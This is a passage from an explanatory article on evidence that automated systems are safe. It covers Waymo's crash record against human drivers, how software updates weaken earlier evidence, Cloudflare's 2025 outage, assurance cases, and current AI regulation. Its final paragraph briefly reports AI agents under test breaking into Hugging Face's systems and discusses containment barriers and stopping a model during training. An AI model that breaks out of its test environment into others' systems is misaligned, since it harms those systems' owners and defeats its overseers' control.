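| Motorcyclist hurt | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The last two rows follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The ranges account only for chance variation in Waymo's counts, not for uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger. The count of three serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

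These are a company's figures about its own product, but the crash reports are public and the method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made their own comparison. Their paper is a preprint and covers only 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver.

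The main difficulty in comparing Waymo with human drivers was that Waymo must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which gave Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% range 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (range 68% to 89%).

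The judgements were subjective, but the companies' crash reports give some reason to trust them. The reports recorded police involvement in 68% of the cases where Teoh and colleagues had answered yes, 42% where they had answered maybe and 16% where they had answered no. The smaller categories contain too few crashes to support firm conclusions. Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human one, but this was based on three crashes, and the range runs from 62% below to 269% above. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, also based on few crashes.

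### Which human drivers?

The size of the improvement depends on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since driving is riskier downtown than in the suburbs, but they account for much of the 90% reduction it reports for the city. In the IIHS data, the reduction is about 76%.

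Both benchmarks include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They are therefore suitable for judging whether replacing today's drivers makes roads safer, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of such a driver, but nobody records how many miles attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their real crash rate. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with people driving recent car models, a stricter benchmark than the average driver. According to Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers over 25 million miles.

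Empty cars also improve the injury figures, because a crash with fewer people in it is less likely to hurt someone. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain the whole improvement, though they may still explain some of the drop in injuries.

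Interpreting a crash record also requires knowing who caused the crashes. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, which reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit by other vehicles only about 40% less often.

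The results apply to one company in places it chose. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the 41 reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars can't be converted into a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but doesn't measure how often crashes happen. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current federal data are too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

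### Can Waymo claim fewer deaths?

Not yet. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of going 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

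Over 271.3 million miles, drivers with that rate would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars have been in at least two. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo and another car hit him. Waymo's cars seem not to have caused either death, but both crashes count because the human rate also includes drivers who were hit and weren't at fault.

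If two fatal crashes is the right count, Waymo's rate is a third of the human rate, but the 95% range runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance, which is close to the usual 5% limit. With no further fatal crash, the whole range would fall below the human rate at about 330 million miles. Waymo could reach that distance soon, but the mileage should be fixed in advance, as with the bank's tests.

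The answer also depends on the benchmark. The RAND study used the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes motorways and counts each death once, while the IIHS figure counts each vehicle in a fatal crash on city streets. By the national figure, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so Waymo's total of two is no evidence of a difference. Even a clear result would show only that Waymo is better than human drivers. Measuring its fatal crash rate to within about 20% by the RAND study's method would take 13 billion miles if that rate stays at its present level.

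Fewer deaths seem likely, though the evidence is indirect. Serious crashes have fallen sharply, and the cars don't speed or have human drivers who might be drunk. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused these crashes, so the simulation can't include a new kind of crash that only software would cause, possibly in many cars at once.

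### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools the miles because smaller groups would give less certain results, and says that a separate process, described in its safety case, determines whether each new version is ready. So the record is good evidence about how Waymo builds and checks its software, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

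At the past year's average pace, a new version of Waymo's driving software would cover 20 million miles in about six weeks. At Waymo's usual rate, it should have 13 or 14 injury crashes over that distance. If the update doubled that rate, there would be about 27, and the company would probably notice. But if the update made serious crashes five times as frequent, the expected number would be only 1.1, with a one-in-three chance of none, so Waymo could replace the version before anyone found out about the increase.

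For the bank, it is more efficient to examine only the decisions that an update changes:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions changed × share of changed decisions that are newly wrong

The bank can measure the share of decisions the update changes by running both versions on the same live payments. Suppose the update changes one decision in 10,000, or 864 a day. After three and a half days, checkers have 3,000 changed decisions to review. If they find none that are newly wrong, they can be 95% confident that the update makes at most one in 1,000 of its changed decisions newly wrong, and so adds no more than 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate. Without the comparison, they would need to check 30 million payments to support the same limit.

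This reduces the amount of checking but doesn't shorten the wait. The checkers need about 945,000 changed decisions to show that the update adds no more than the bank's whole allowance for serious errors, and collecting that many takes three years. The method also gives no information about payments that haven't started arriving yet, and it works only if the old failure rate is still right. The bank would therefore keep its guard and reviewers in place however good the comparison looked.

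Retiring a model needs similar care. Knight's losses came from an order function that it had stopped using nine years earlier but never removed. The bank should remove the old model's access to the payment network and check that nothing else calls it. If the bank keeps a copy for emergencies, it has to keep testing that copy, because a two-year-old model was not trained on this year's frauds. It also has to keep the old model's decision records, since some customers report fraud weeks later.

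### Cloudflare's feature file

The data a model uses can cause a failure even when nobody changes the model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The feature file, which lists the traits the model considers, caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A program that queried this database every few minutes to build the feature file then began receiving many entries twice. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and on Cloudflare's newer traffic system the software crashed instead of rejecting the file, so visitors saw error pages. The older system kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero,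 so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

Engineers were applying the permission change to the database one part at a time, but each feature file went to the entire network within minutes. The gradual update also made the problem harder to find. Every five minutes, the program produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database answered, so the network recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to fail at the same time. They stopped sending out new files at 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

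An automated test detected trouble at 11:31, three minutes after customers saw the first errors. If Cloudflare had sent each file to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes before sending it to the rest, that test would probably have stopped the bad file. Cloudflare stresses that the file has to spread quickly because attackers change their methods, but responding to new bots five minutes later seems minor compared with three hours of errors.

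In its first account of the outage, Cloudflare said it planned to check its own files as strictly as customers' files and to add more kill switches, but it did not list releasing changes in stages among the remedies. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that another outage followed on 5 December. Later that month, Cloudflare announced that it would also release configuration changes in controlled stages. The bank should do this with changes to its lists of blocked accounts, its fraud labels and any other data that its model reads automatically.

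### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case puts all this evidence into one argument. It starts with a main claim, such as that the bank will release no more than one large fraudulent transfer a year. Engineers divide this into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

Suppose the model has handled 90,000 large transfers in tests without a serious error. This supports an error rate of at most one in 30,000, which at 864 large transfers a day allows up to about 10.5 serious errors a year. If reviewers catch 80% of the model's mistakes, up to 2.1 remain, which is twice the limit. This problem becomes visible only when the two results are combined. The bank can triple the testing, find a way for reviewers to catch 91% of the mistakes, or state that it accepts up to about two such losses a year.

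The argument also depends on claims that aren't expressed as numbers, such as the claim that the test transfers resemble real ones. Doubts about these claims add up, so engineers who are 95% sure of each of five claims may be only 75% sure that all five are true.

People can also write a well-organized safety case to support a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and left about 40% of the listed hazards open.

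Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format encourages this, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that supports them. She thought it would be better to have them look for ways the system is unsafe. Supporters answer that a good case must include the doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, engineers record each reason a claim might be false, then either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

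This helps only if someone has the time to look for doubts and the power to delay the release. The bank could give that job to people whose bonuses don't depend on the launch date. It could also write down before the tests which results would stop the release, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards. Outside evidence such as the IIHS study is also valuable because its researchers did not have to defend a decision to put the cars on the road.

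### What current guidance and law require

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable, they are sensitive to small changes in input, and they are updated rapidly. It therefore advises test teams to join a project early, help write testable requirements, use formal methods alongside physical tests, and continue to validate systems in service. The guidebook is written for government testers and leaves systems based only on hand-written rules to ordinary software testing. The first edition postpones a fuller treatment of generative AI, so its guidance is least developed for AI agents, which now raise the most questions.

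Carmakers can follow ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a failure rate for a learned model. The older car standard ISO 26262 gives failure rates, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most critical functions, but these apply to random hardware faults, not software mistakes.

In 2024, EASA published its second concept paper on machine learning in aviation. This guidance covers how applicants should manage training data and show that a model generalises, and it assumes that the model stops learning before approval. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. That standard would count towards certification only once a regulator accepted it.

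Regulation 2022/1426, the European rule in force on the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, and lets manufacturers propose another measure if they can justify it. At 25 miles an hour, this limit equals four deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the American rate that RAND used. A zero-failure test would require 750 million miles without a death, so Waymo's mileage would be too small to show that it meets this limit, even if there had been no deaths.

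The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers will then have to declare a system's accuracy and keep that accuracy at an appropriate level throughout the system's life. They will have to design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and under the Act those people should be aware of automation bias. Providers must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

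A substantial modification will require a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. No other rule in the Act comes closer to addressing how updates weaken earlier evidence. But the Act sets no failure rate, and these duties do not apply to many machine-speed systems. The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, which would probably exclude the bank's model, and leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law.

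In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run, which trains a model at the limit of current abilities, may continue. The requirement, still only a proposal, would apply much earlier than a product launch. That makes sense after agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems two months before the proposal. However, a model in training has no operating record and its abilities may change from week to week, so a convincing case would have to rely mainly on the barriers around the model and on how quickly staff could stop it. The developer would already have spent heavily on the run when it wrote the case, so an outside reviewer would need the authority to keep the run paused.
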